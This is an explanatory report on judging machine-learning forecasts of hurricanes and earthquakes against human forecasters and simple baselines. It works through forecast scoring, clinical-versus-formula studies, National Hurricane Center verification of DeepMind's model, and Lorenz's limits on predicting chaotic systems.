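# Judging machine-learning forecasts of weather and earthquakes against human experts and simple baselines

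## Weather, earthquakes and how forecasts are scored

Machine learning has changed weather forecasting much more than earthquake forecasting. AI models now lead in forecasting hurricane tracks, the paths that storms take, and Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by a Miami television station's hurricane specialist, puts Google DeepMind's model ahead of the official forecasters as well. Hurricane tracks now look like a clear exception to the old maxim that nobody should expect a model to beat a human expert who has the same data. Neural networks that learn from earthquake records have had trouble beating a simple statistical model, even before any comparison with human experts. In *EarthquakeNPP*, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) found that none of the networks they tested did better than that model. Much of the difference between the two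 fields comes from what each can observe and how soon its forecasters find out that they were wrong.

### Chaos and the starting state

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states will eventually develop into quite different weather. The faults that produce earthquakes may be chaotic too. A toy rule shows how this can happen without any randomness. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the digit before the decimal point, and repeats with the result. Here are the results for two starting numbers that differ by a thousandth.

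| Step | Starting from 0.200 | Starting from 0.201 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.912 | 0.512 |

If the error doubles at every step, someone who measures the start as 0.200 when it is really 0.201 has a decent forecast for six steps and a worthless one by the ninth. Making the first error ten times smaller adds only three or four more steps. The atmosphere is more complicated, because errors grow at different speeds on different scales, but the usual estimate is that detailed weather forecasts stop being useful after roughly two weeks, however good the model is.

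A forecast depends heavily on its initial conditions, the estimate of the system's present state from which it starts. Satellites, aircraft and ground stations don't measure the whole atmosphere at once, so forecasting centres fill the gaps with their own most recent forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global models, calls the result an analysis and describes it as a physically consistent blend of new observations with a short forecast from the previous analysis (ECMWF, 2023). The initial conditions therefore already depend a good deal on the model's earlier output.

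From there, a physics-based model numerically solves the equations that govern the motion of the atmosphere on a grid, advancing the whole state in short time steps until it reaches the day in question. When Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) compared their own model with ECMWF's main single forecast in *GraphCast*, the ECMWF forecast took about an hour to cover ten days. They also note that experts can improve a physics-based model with better approximations and bigger computers, but have few practical ways to use the vast archive of past weather to improve it.

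An AI weather model learns from that archive. GraphCast, an early example from Google DeepMind, takes the present state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own output as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps and under a minute to run. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or some 235 million numbers. The model contains no equations of motion. Lam and colleagues tuned its 36.7 million parameters on the weather of 1979 to 2017 to bring its output as close as they could to what actually followed. They scored it on single six-hour steps at first, and on twelve steps in a row, or three days, by the end of training.

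The record of what "had actually followed" is itself a reconstruction. The training data were a reanalysis, a gridded history of the weather that ECMWF makes by running a modern analysis system over decades of old observations. The current version, ERA5, has been the common training set for AI weather models around the world, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis*. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that today's best AI models generally take both their training data and their initial conditions from systems that include a physics-based model, and would get worse if those systems did.

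Newer models of both kinds usually produce an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts made from slightly different starting conditions or with different random draws. The spread among the forecasts gives probabilities. DeepMind's newest experimental hurricane system runs 64 forecasts at a time.

### What each field can observe

Weather forecasters get a new picture of the whole atmosphere several times a day. ECMWF's main model takes in observations in four windows, centred on midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00 UTC, and a forecast for tomorrow can be checked tomorrow. When Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on a single year, 2018, they had about 730 forecasts to score for each variable and lead time. One day's weather resembles the next, so these forecasts are not independent, but there are enough of them to identify a bad model quickly.

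Seismologists have no comparable data for faults. They would most want to know the stress on each fault and how close it is to slipping, but *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* (Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza, 2025) describes the buildup of stress as hard both to measure and to model. They work instead from an earthquake catalogue, a list of recorded earthquakes with time, place and magnitude. A catalogue shows where stress has already been released, and a model has to infer how much remains. The purely neural model used for comparison in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes as input only the times and magnitudes of the latest twenty earthquakes. Other neural models add locations, but these inputs are still far smaller than the 235 million numbers in each weather state.

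Physics-based earthquake models calculate how each earthquake shifts the stress on neighbouring faults, which requires good estimates of friction, rock properties and fault geometry. Mousavi and colleagues say these models can compete with statistical models when that information is available, but purely statistical models often do better. AI weather models learned from a reanalysis, which exists only because physics-based weather models were already good enough to fill the gaps between observations. Seismology has no comparable simulator, so it has no comparable record for AI models to learn from.

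Large earthquakes are also rare. A given place may have a major one only once a century, while even well-monitored regions have just a few decades of high-quality digital data. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven years in which its study region had 597 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, the largest of which was a single magnitude 7.2. Machine learning has greatly increased the number of earthquakes in catalogues, by about a factor of ten for one Oklahoma sequence. The added earthquakes are small, so although they may well carry useful information, they don't provide more examples of large ones.

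It is unclear how much of the difficulty better data would remove. Mousavi and colleagues note that faults behave unpredictably even in the laboratory, where researchers can measure far more than they can several kilometres underground, which suggests that missing data is only part of the problem.

### Forecast and prediction

Seismologists distinguish earthquake predictions from forecasts, though most people treat the terms as the same. A prediction specifies an event precisely enough to act on, such as Mousavi and colleagues' example of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in San Francisco on 15 July 2050 at 3:00 pm. A forecast gives a probability for a stated area, period and magnitude range, such as a 20% chance of magnitude 6.0 or more in Southern California within 30 years. Early-warning systems instead detect a rupture that has already begun and send an alert seconds to minutes before the strong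 shaking.

No method of predicting earthquakes has held up, so seismologists issue forecasts instead. These can be much more detailed than a single probability. The daily forecasts in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* give the expected number of earthquakes for every 0.1-degree square across California and every tenth of a magnitude from 3.95 upwards. Nearly all of those numbers are tiny.

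A good forecast of this kind can still look bad on the day of a large earthquake. Bayona and colleagues found that every model they tested expected too few earthquakes on the days when the Ferndale, El Mayor–Cucapah, Brawley and Mendocino sequences struck. Models like these give a large shock a low probability on any particular day unless the area is already unusually active. One event can't show whether a low probability was right or wrong, so the models have to be judged by scoring many forecasts together against a simpler baseline.

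### Baselines and scores

A baseline is a simple forecast that a model must beat to justify its complexity. Weather forecasting has two standard baselines. Climatology forecasts the long-run average for the place and date, and persistence forecasts no change from now. If a town averages 24 degrees on 10 July and reached 29 on the 9th, climatology forecasts 24 for the 10th and persistence forecasts 29. Persistence tends to be harder to beat a day ahead, and climatology two weeks ahead.

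The US National Hurricane Center's baseline for storm tracks, CLIPER5, combines persistence and climatology. It uses the storm's current motion and the tracks of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, treat its errors as the "no-skill" level. For earthquakes, the nearest thing to climatology is a fixed map of long-run rates, which Bayona and colleagues used as their benchmark. ETAS, the statistical model that the neural networks have struggled to beat, is a much stronger baseline because it raises the expected rate after every earthquake.

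Root-mean-square error, the most common measure of how far a weather forecast misses, is the square root of the average squared error. If the errors are 3, −3, 1, −1 and 0 degrees, their squares add up to 20 and average 4, so the root-mean-square error is 2 degrees. This is larger than the average size of the errors, 1.6 degrees, because squaring gives big misses more weight.

An error of 2 degrees means little until one knows how hard the days were. The skill score puts it against a baseline:

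skill = 1 − (model error ÷ baseline error)

If climatology had an error of 4 degrees over the same days, the model's skill is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. A model with an error of 4 would have zero skill, and one with an error of 5 would have a skill of −0.25. Local 10 reports negative skill for the storm-strength forecasts of ECMWF's AI model, although the model can do well on tracks. Cangialosi and colleagues express the same score as a percentage. Official Atlantic track forecasts had a skill of 72% at 48 hours in 2025, so their average error was 28% of CLIPER5's.

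Dividing by the baseline also roughly corrects for how difficult a year was to forecast. Between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours but only 23% at five days, so the correction is weaker for long forecasts.

Readers need to know the baseline to interpret a skill score. A model with an error of 2 degrees that scores 0.5 against climatology scores only 0.09 against a rival with an error of 2.2 degrees. The sign can also mislead. Lam and colleagues reverse the subtraction, so a negative score in their charts means that GraphCast beat ECMWF's model.

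Earthquake forecasts need a different kind of score, because there is no temperature to miss by so many degrees. The usual choice is the log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model placed on what actually happened. For a model that outputs a rate of earthquakes over time, the calculation is:

log-likelihood = sum of ln(rate at each earthquake) − total number of earthquakes expected

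The sum rewards a high rate when earthquakes struck. Subtracting the total stops a model from scoring well by forecasting a high rate all the time.

Suppose two earthquakes occur in ten days. Model A forecasts a steady 0.2 earthquakes a day, or 2 in all, and its log-likelihood is 2 × ln 0.2 − 2, or −5.22. Model B also forecasts 2 in all, but with 0.1 a day on eight days and 0.6 on the other two, and both earthquakes fall on those two days. Its log-likelihood is 2 × ln 0.6 − 2, or −3.02. A model that forecast 0.6 on all ten days would match Model B's rate on the days of the earthquakes, but it would forecast 6 earthquakes in all and score −7.02, worse than either. A model that puts the rate at zero where an earthquake then occurs scores minus infinity.

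Information gain is the difference in log-likelihood between a model and its baseline, divided by the number of earthquakes. Model B's gain over Model A is 2.20 ÷ 2, or 1.10 per earthquake. Since e^1.10 is about 3, B's rate was about three times A's when the earthquakes happened.

Real gains over a strong baseline can be much smaller. A gain of 0.1 per earthquake means the model gave about 10% more probability than the baseline to what happened, since e to the power 0.1 is 1.105. Over 100 earthquakes, the model gives the whole sequence about 22,000 times the probability that the baseline does, which is overwhelming evidence that the model is better. Yet the same gain might only raise tomorrow's chance of an earthquake from 1.0% to 1.1%, which is too small a change for a mayor to act on.

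Papers also measure information gain in different units. Stockman and colleagues compute it per earthquake, while Bayona and colleagues compute it per grid square in which at least one earthquake occurred. In one of their test periods, 214 earthquakes fell in only 89 squares, so gains from the two papers are not directly comparable.

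## Comparing a model with human experts

Beating CLIPER5 or climatology shows that a model has learned something, but most people who hear about a new forecasting model want to know whether it beats the experts. The old maxim wrongly implies that no model should beat an expert who has the same data. It resembles two sound pieces of advice about choosing problems for computers, but it assumes that their converses are also true.

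### The maxim and its logic

Builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, needed a quick way to pick suitable problems. Middlesex University's *What Tasks are Expert Systems Good For* gives the rule that any problem an in-house expert frequently solves in a phone call of 10 to 30 minutes can become an expert system. An expert on the phone can't see or touch anything and must rely on the facts the caller describes, and half an hour limits how much reasoning the expert can do, so a programmer has some hope of writing down both the facts and the reasoning.

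Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, gives similar advice to teams choosing a project. He tells them to show a person exactly the data the system would receive and see whether the person can do the task. Someone sitting in a car can nearly always tell which lamp of a traffic light is lit, but someone who sees only the car's photo of it sometimes can't, because most cameras handle contrast worse than the eye does. A learning algorithm will probably fail on the same photo. Ng has watched teams work for a long time on systems for spotting product defects before they noticed that nobody could see the defects in the pictures.

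Ng uses this test for images, speech and similar material, which people interpret very well. For tables of records, he asks whether the inputs contain information about the outcome. A customer's past purchases help to predict the next ones, but the past prices of a single share are nearly useless on their own for predicting its future price. Earthquake catalogues and weather states are more like these tables. Nobody can glance at a weather state of 235 million numbers and see next week's weather the way they would recognise a cat in a photo.

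Both pieces of advice go from human success to machine success: if a person can do it with these data, a machine probably can too. The maxim goes from human failure to machine failure, which doesn't follow. Take the lowest average error that any method could reach with a given set of data. An expert is one method of turning the data into an answer, and a model is another, so:

best possible error ≤ expert's error

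best possible error ≤ model's error

These two lines don't show that either the expert or the model is better. An expert's record shows that at least that level of skill is possible with the data, but not how much more is possible.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) gives an example in which an untrained person misdiagnoses 15% of X-rays, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. Ng takes 2% as his estimate of the best possible error, and adds that the true figure could be lower but can't be higher. A model with an error of 10% therefore has at least 8 percentage points of avoidable error, and a model might still beat the doctors by reaching 1%. The doctors and the model must also have the same data here. If the doctors had examined the patients too, their 2% would no longer show what error is possible from X-rays alone.

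Ng also lists tasks on which machines already beat people, such as predicting how someone will rate a film, how long a delivery will take or whether to approve a loan. These tasks look more like forecasting than like recognising cats. He expects progress to slow once a machine has passed human performance, because people can no longer give it better answers to learn from or easily spot its mistakes. Weather forecasting mostly avoids this problem because observations provide the right answers. Forecasters can check a predicted storm track against the actual one within a few days.

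### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas for about a century. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked which does better when both have the same information and the question has only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. He concluded that the formula would never do worse. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reviews the evidence and offers an explanation for it.

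One of the earliest tests took place in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each candidate for parole a 1 or a 0 on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and added up the scores. He then compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men.

| | Correct among men predicted to succeed | Correct among men predicted to violate parole |
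|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score, a sum of 21 ones and zeros, assigned every man to one group or the other. The score still did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both measures.

Most later studies had similar results. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. According to Recht's summary of their counts, the formula was at least five percentage points better in 46% of the comparisons, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in under 6%. In a second meta-analysis, of 48 comparisons, the formula did better in 52%, the two roughly tied in 38%, and the clinician did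 better in 10%.

Recht thinks the result follows almost automatically from how researchers score forecasts. Suppose a set of readings comes before rain on 70 days out of 100. The Brier score, a common measure for probabilities, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. Always forecasting 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A forecaster with the same readings might say 90% on the half of the days when she feels sure and 50% on the rest. If her feeling has no connection with the rain, her average is 0.25. Nobody with only these readings can expect to beat 0.21, so any departure from the observed rate makes the expected average worse.

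An expert could do better than the statistical table if she knew something that the readings leave out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but said someone should count how often their exceptions turn out right. If the exceptions are right less often than the table, people should stick to the table.

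Recht's argument is about the best rule anyone could pick after seeing all the outcomes. A real rule has to estimate the 70% from past cases, which works only if there are enough of them and the future resembles the past. Recht warns that rules about people quickly become outdated for this reason. AI weather models have decades of global data to learn from, but the atmosphere never returns to exactly the same state, so the network has to learn which past states are similar enough to be useful. There are so few past cases of large earthquakes that any estimated rate is unreliable, and a formula loses much of its advantage.

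Some experts are also much better than others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable judgment when their field has stable regularities and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Burgess's prison psychiatrists had little of either, so they were much easier to beat than hurricane forecasters, who have a lot of both. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific, each giving positions for up to eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead. Nobody has shown comparable human skill in predicting earthquakes, so there is no expert performance for an earthquake model to match.

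### What forecasters add to computer guidance

The Center's forecasters use their own judgment to make the official forecast, drawing on a range of models and on consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast. The simplest aids average the models. A more elaborate one, HCCA, gives more weight to models that have done well and corrects for their usual biases.

Most of the skill that the official track forecasts show against CLIPER5 comes from the models, so some critics have proposed judging forecasters against the consensus, an automatic blend of models. Cangialosi and colleagues found that over the 2023 to 2025 seasons the official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the best consensus aids and were about 5% ahead of the best single model, ECMWF's physics-based one. By the time DeepMind's model arrived, then, forecasters had more or less stopped adding accuracy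 to a good blend, at least on tracks.

The official forecasters did a little better in 2025. Their 48-hour track error in the Atlantic was 49.2 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km), 6% lower than HCCA's 52.5 on the same forecasts. In the eastern Pacific they beat every consensus aid at lead times of two days or more. This may be partly because they had begun to consult DeepMind's model, which was added to their guidance that year, but one season is too little evidence to be sure.

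Human forecasters have predicted rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind within a day, better than models have. The Center scores these forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the number of times rapid intensification occurred or was forecast. A forecaster who catches 8 of 20 cases and raises 4 false alarms scores 8 ÷ 24, or 0.33. Someone who never forecasts it scores zero, because correct forecasts of no rapid intensification don't count. Over 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models and caught more of the cases in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Most of that period predates AI models at the Center, so the comparison is mainly with older tools.

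The official forecasts also changed less from one update to the next than the leading models' forecasts did, which matters a good deal to anyone planning an evacuation.

### DeepMind's model and the official forecast

Most specialised models predict either a storm's track or its strength well. The track depends on winds across a large part of the globe, while the strength depends on processes near the storm's core. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a single model that predicts both. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. In 2025 the model produced 50 forecasts at a time, and the Center scored their average.

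The table gives average errors for 2025 from the Center's own verification. Track errors are in nautical miles, and intensity errors (errors in the storm's maximum sustained wind) are in knots.

| | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic track, DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
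| Eastern Pacific track, DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic intensity, official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic intensity, DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track errors were 15 to 18% smaller than those of the official forecasts at one to three days ahead, and about the same at four and five days. In the eastern Pacific, the errors were about equal for the first day and a half. After that DeepMind's were smaller, by 27% at four days and 22% at five.

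Cangialosi and colleagues call DeepMind's lead over the official forecast in the Atlantic slight. At 72 hours, the baseline CLIPER5 had an error of 293.5 nautical miles. DeepMind's error was 77% smaller than that, and the official forecast's was 72% smaller. The lead looks slight by this measure of skill, but DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's.

The size of DeepMind's lead also depends on which forecasts it is compared with. Google DeepMind reports a gain of more than a day over other leading models on storms from 2023 and 2024, so its three-day forecasts are about as good as their two-day ones. The Center's 2025 figures for the Atlantic are consistent with this. DeepMind's error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the 65.2 that ECMWF's physics-based model had at 48 hours. The official forecast had an error of 62.2 at 60 hours and 81.4 at 72, which puts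 DeepMind only about nine hours ahead of the human forecasters.

These averages cover fewer storms than the number of forecasts suggests. The five-day Atlantic comparison has 59 forecasts, but the Center issues one every six hours, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The comparison also leaves out the season's first two Atlantic storms, because DeepMind's model was not yet available, and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The 3% gap at five days in the Atlantic is therefore no evidence that the forecasters were better at that range. The three-day lead is more convincing because it appears in both oceans.

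The forecasters predicted intensity about as well as DeepMind's model in the Atlantic and better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

Like DeepMind's model, ECMWF's AI model beat the forecasters on tracks, with lower errors than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

DeepMind's lead on tracks continued in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for storms up to 6 September. DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast by up to 30% at five days and was about level with it on intensity, where HCCA did best. One of several new models may come out on top by luck in any single season, but this second season is better evidence than the first because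 forecasters had already picked out DeepMind's model as the one to watch.

The 30% must come mostly from the Pacific. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency that runs the Center, counts ten named storms in the Atlantic and one hurricane, Isaias, which formed in October (*Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). The Pacific had a record number of storms. DeepMind's five-day lead in the eastern Pacific was 22% in 2025, so a strong five-day result is expected in a year with so many Pacific storms. The Atlantic result at that range is still uncertain. The Center dated its 2025 report 30 March 2026, so its own count for 2026 is probably some months away.

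### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias hit Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 hurricane. The physics-based models at first forecast a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore farther west, towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Panhandle from the start.

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina. HurriLab scored each ensemble on its track error and on how closely its members agreed, adjusting the score so that larger ensembles gained no advantage from their size. All the current versions of DeepMind's model were almost tied for first place, followed by ECMWF's AI ensemble and then a new AI version of GFS, the main American global model. The two physics-based ensembles, from ECMWF and GFS, were far behind. Their track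 errors were more than double the five-year average, and they predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

Isaias is good evidence that AI models can beat physics-based ones on a hard case. It is weaker evidence that they can beat human forecasters, because HurriLab ranked models against one another. The human forecasters did better on the storm's intensity, according to the National Hurricane Center's director, Michael Brennan, who said that DeepMind's model did less well than the Center's own blended forecast (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

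John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, two of the four people who wrote the Center's 2025 verification, also co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper on the model. So did James Franklin and Wallace Hogsett, HurriLab's founder, who led the adoption of AI models at the Center before he left. This overlap probably doesn't matter much for average track error, a distance that anyone can recalculate from the published positions. It matters more when an analyst has to choose a score or a storm to discuss.

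### Unequal data and different aims

Taken literally, the maxim requires the expert and the model to work from the same data. In the hurricane contest, the forecasters had more data than the model. They could look directly at satellite images and aircraft reports, which reach a global AI model mainly through the analysis it starts from. They could also see the model's own forecast. The Center's comparison uses only model versions that are ready before the official forecast goes out, so the forecasters could usually use DeepMind's track, although the Center notes that forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive on time.

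If the forecasters had copied DeepMind's track every time, they would have matched its accuracy, so on average their departures from it made the three-day Atlantic forecasts worse. Those departures were understandable, because 2025 was the first season in which the Center used AI models in its operations. Until the end of that season, forecasters had no grounds to trust a new model over tools with years of results behind them.

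The model beat experts who had more information than it did, including its own forecast. This is stronger evidence against the maxim than a win on equal terms would be. Specialists also curated the storm tracks the model learned from, so it contains some of the experts' knowledge.

The forecasters were aiming for steadiness as well as a low average error. Computer models can swing from one run to the next, so the Center prefers to move its track gradually until a change is clearly real. Suppose a model's new run shifts landfall 60 miles east, and the forecaster moves the official track by 30. If the next run confirms the shift, the official forecast was 30 miles worse than it needed to be for six hours. If the next run swings back, the forecaster has spared people on the coast two large changes of plan. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, and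 cites Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, as an example. DeepMind's track errors for Lowell were much lower than the official ones, but its early forecasts jumped about far more.

Forecasters' tendency to stay close to their previous tracks must account for some of DeepMind's lead, but it is hard to say how much, since nobody knows what tracks they would have drawn otherwise. This tendency may not make their forecasts less accurate when a model's swings between runs are mostly noise. A forecaster who moves halfway toward each new run is averaging successive runs, and an average of noisy forecasts is often more accurate than the latest one alone.

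Human forecasters and models work together more than they compete. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, was difficult to forecast because the winds steering it were weak and the models disagreed. NOAA reports that four days before landfall the official forecast predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, with a track error of 11 nautical miles. The official five-day errors for the storm were about half the recent average, and Google DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better. Google DeepMind says its model helped the National Hurricane Center predict the storm's landfall and rapid intensification. The published scores can't show how much of that success is due to the forecasters and how much to the model.

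### Making the comparison fair

Anyone who wants to know whether a model beats experts at any kind of forecasting should check four things, or arrange them if the test hasn't been run yet.

1. List what each side had to work from. An expert who wins with extra information may simply have had better data, like the person sitting in Ng's car. A model that wins against a better-informed expert has passed a harder test than the maxim sets.

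2. Hold both sides to the same deadline. For a forecast that starts from the situation at 12:00 UTC, the Center publishes at 15:00, but the GFS run for 12:00 isn't ready until about 16:00. The Center therefore takes the run from 6:00 and shifts it so that its position for 12:00 matches where the storm really was. Comparing the 16:00 output with the 15:00 forecast would give the model an advantage that no forecaster could have used. AI models run much faster, but they still have to wait for their starting analysis.

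3. Score both on exactly the same cases. The official 48-hour Atlantic track error in 2025 was 53.4 nautical miles over the whole season, and 49.2 on the forecasts for which DeepMind and the other models were also available. Setting DeepMind's 41.4 against the first figure would make its lead 22%, when on the same cases it was 16%. In the eastern Pacific the mistake works the other way. At five days it would cut DeepMind's lead from 22% to 13%.

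4. Decide whether the expert may use the model, and say so with the result. Ideally the forecasters draw one track before they open the model's output and another afterwards, and the test scores both of them along with the model. The first track shows what the expert can do without the model, and the second shows whether the expert improves on it. This is Meehl's answer to the broken leg, applied to storms. If the second track is worse than the model's on average, the forecasters should override the model less often, or only in the kinds of storm where their changes have helped.

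## Estimating how far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast

Researchers can estimate how far ahead even an excellent forecast of a chaotic system could stay useful, which can't be learned from an expert's record. For a simple system, the estimate takes only three measurements and one formula. The atmosphere doesn't fit that formula, and the estimate of its limit rests on an argument that Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, published in 1969.

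### The horizon formula

In a simple chaotic system, a tiny error grows exponentially on average:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which a tiny error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance, and solving for that moment gives the horizon:

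T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance ÷ initial error)

In the doubling rule from the start of this report, λ is ln 2, or 0.693 per step. With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives nine steps, which is when the two sequences in the table diverged.

Researchers estimate the initial error by comparing their measurements with those from a better instrument, or by comparing two independent estimates of the same state. The tolerance depends on how the forecast will be used, and a natural choice is the error at which the forecast is no better than climatology. To find λ, they run a good model twice from nearly identical starting states and measure how fast the two runs diverge. If the gap between them grows from 0.001 to 0.037 in four time units, λ is ln 37 ÷ 4, or about 0.90. They average λ over many pairs of runs because errors grow faster from some states than from others.

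Without a model, researchers can look for two past moments when the system was in nearly the same state and measure how quickly they diverged. Lorenz tried this with weather records, but *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* notes that the records were too short to contain close matches. He had to extrapolate from pairs that were already quite different.

The standard example of a chaotic system is a set of three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a heated fluid. With the usual settings, the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is about 0.906 per time unit, so the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is about 1.1 units.

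| Initial error as a share of the tolerance | Horizon in Lyapunov times | Horizon in time units |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1/100 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 15.2 |

Each tenfold improvement in the data adds about 2.5 time units to the forecast range, however good the data already are. The choice of tolerance matters little because doubling it adds less than 0.8 units.

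Rounding inside a computer also counts as an initial error. Lorenz discovered this with an earlier weather model when he restarted a run by typing in .506 from a printout. The computer's memory had held .506127, according to the American Physical Society, and the difference was enough to produce quite different weather.

*How chaotic is chaos*, a Stochastic Lifestyle blog post by the software developer Chris Rackauckas, measures the same effect on the 1963 equations. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, with errors of about 10^−14 at each step, follows the true solution for about 35 time units, close to the 38 the formula gives for a tolerance of 10. To reach 60 units, Rackauckas needed errors of about 10^−32. The formula suggests that 10^−23 would be enough, so his test is probably somewhat strict.

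The formula also gives only an average. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with a small ring of possible starting states in the same equations. The ring hardly grows if it starts in one part of the system, but soon spreads over both halves if it starts in another. Forecasting centres run ensembles partly to find out how quickly small differences in the starting state will grow on a given day.

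### Why better data stop helping

Lorenz's 1963 equations describe motion of essentially one size and speed, while the atmosphere has gusts lasting seconds, thunderstorms lasting an hour or so and weather systems lasting days. The smallest motions change fastest, so they determine the atmosphere's Lyapunov exponent.

In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) work out how turbulence affects the formula for forecast range. On their scaling, air moving at 10 metres a second in eddies a kilometre across has a Lyapunov time of about three thousandths of a second. Extending the forecast by one second would require reducing the initial error by a factor of about 10^137. The formula holds here only while errors in wind speed stay below about 6 centimetres a second, and real measurements start with larger errors than that. The Lyapunov exponent is set by eddies less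 than a millimetre wide, so it is of almost no use for estimating how predictable tomorrow's weather is.

Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors spread from small eddies to large ones. If a forecaster knows every eddy exactly down to some size and nothing about smaller ones, the unknown eddies soon spoil the forecast of eddies twice their size. Those errors then spoil the forecast of the next size up, and so on until they reach the largest weather systems. The forecast horizon is the total time these steps take.

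How long a step takes depends on the size of the eddy. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy's speed grows as the cube root of its size. Its turnover time is its size divided by its speed, so this time grows as size to the power 2/3. An eddy eight times larger moves twice as fast and takes four times as long to turn over.

Going the other way, each halving of size shortens the time by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. If the largest eddy takes 1 unit, the next takes 0.63, then 0.40, then 0.25, and the total is:

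1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

| Smallest eddies known at the start, relative to the largest | Horizon, in turnover times of the largest eddy |
|---|---|
| Same size | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 2.03 |
| 1/32 | 2.53 |
| 1/256 | 2.66 |
| No lower limit | 2.70 |

Observing eddies eight times smaller always achieves three quarters of the remaining possible gain in forecast range, so the range approaches a finite limit. In the 1963 equations, by contrast, each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds the same 2.5 time units. The finite limit is the butterfly effect in the strong sense, the one Lorenz had in mind, although most people use the phrase for any sensitivity to small changes.

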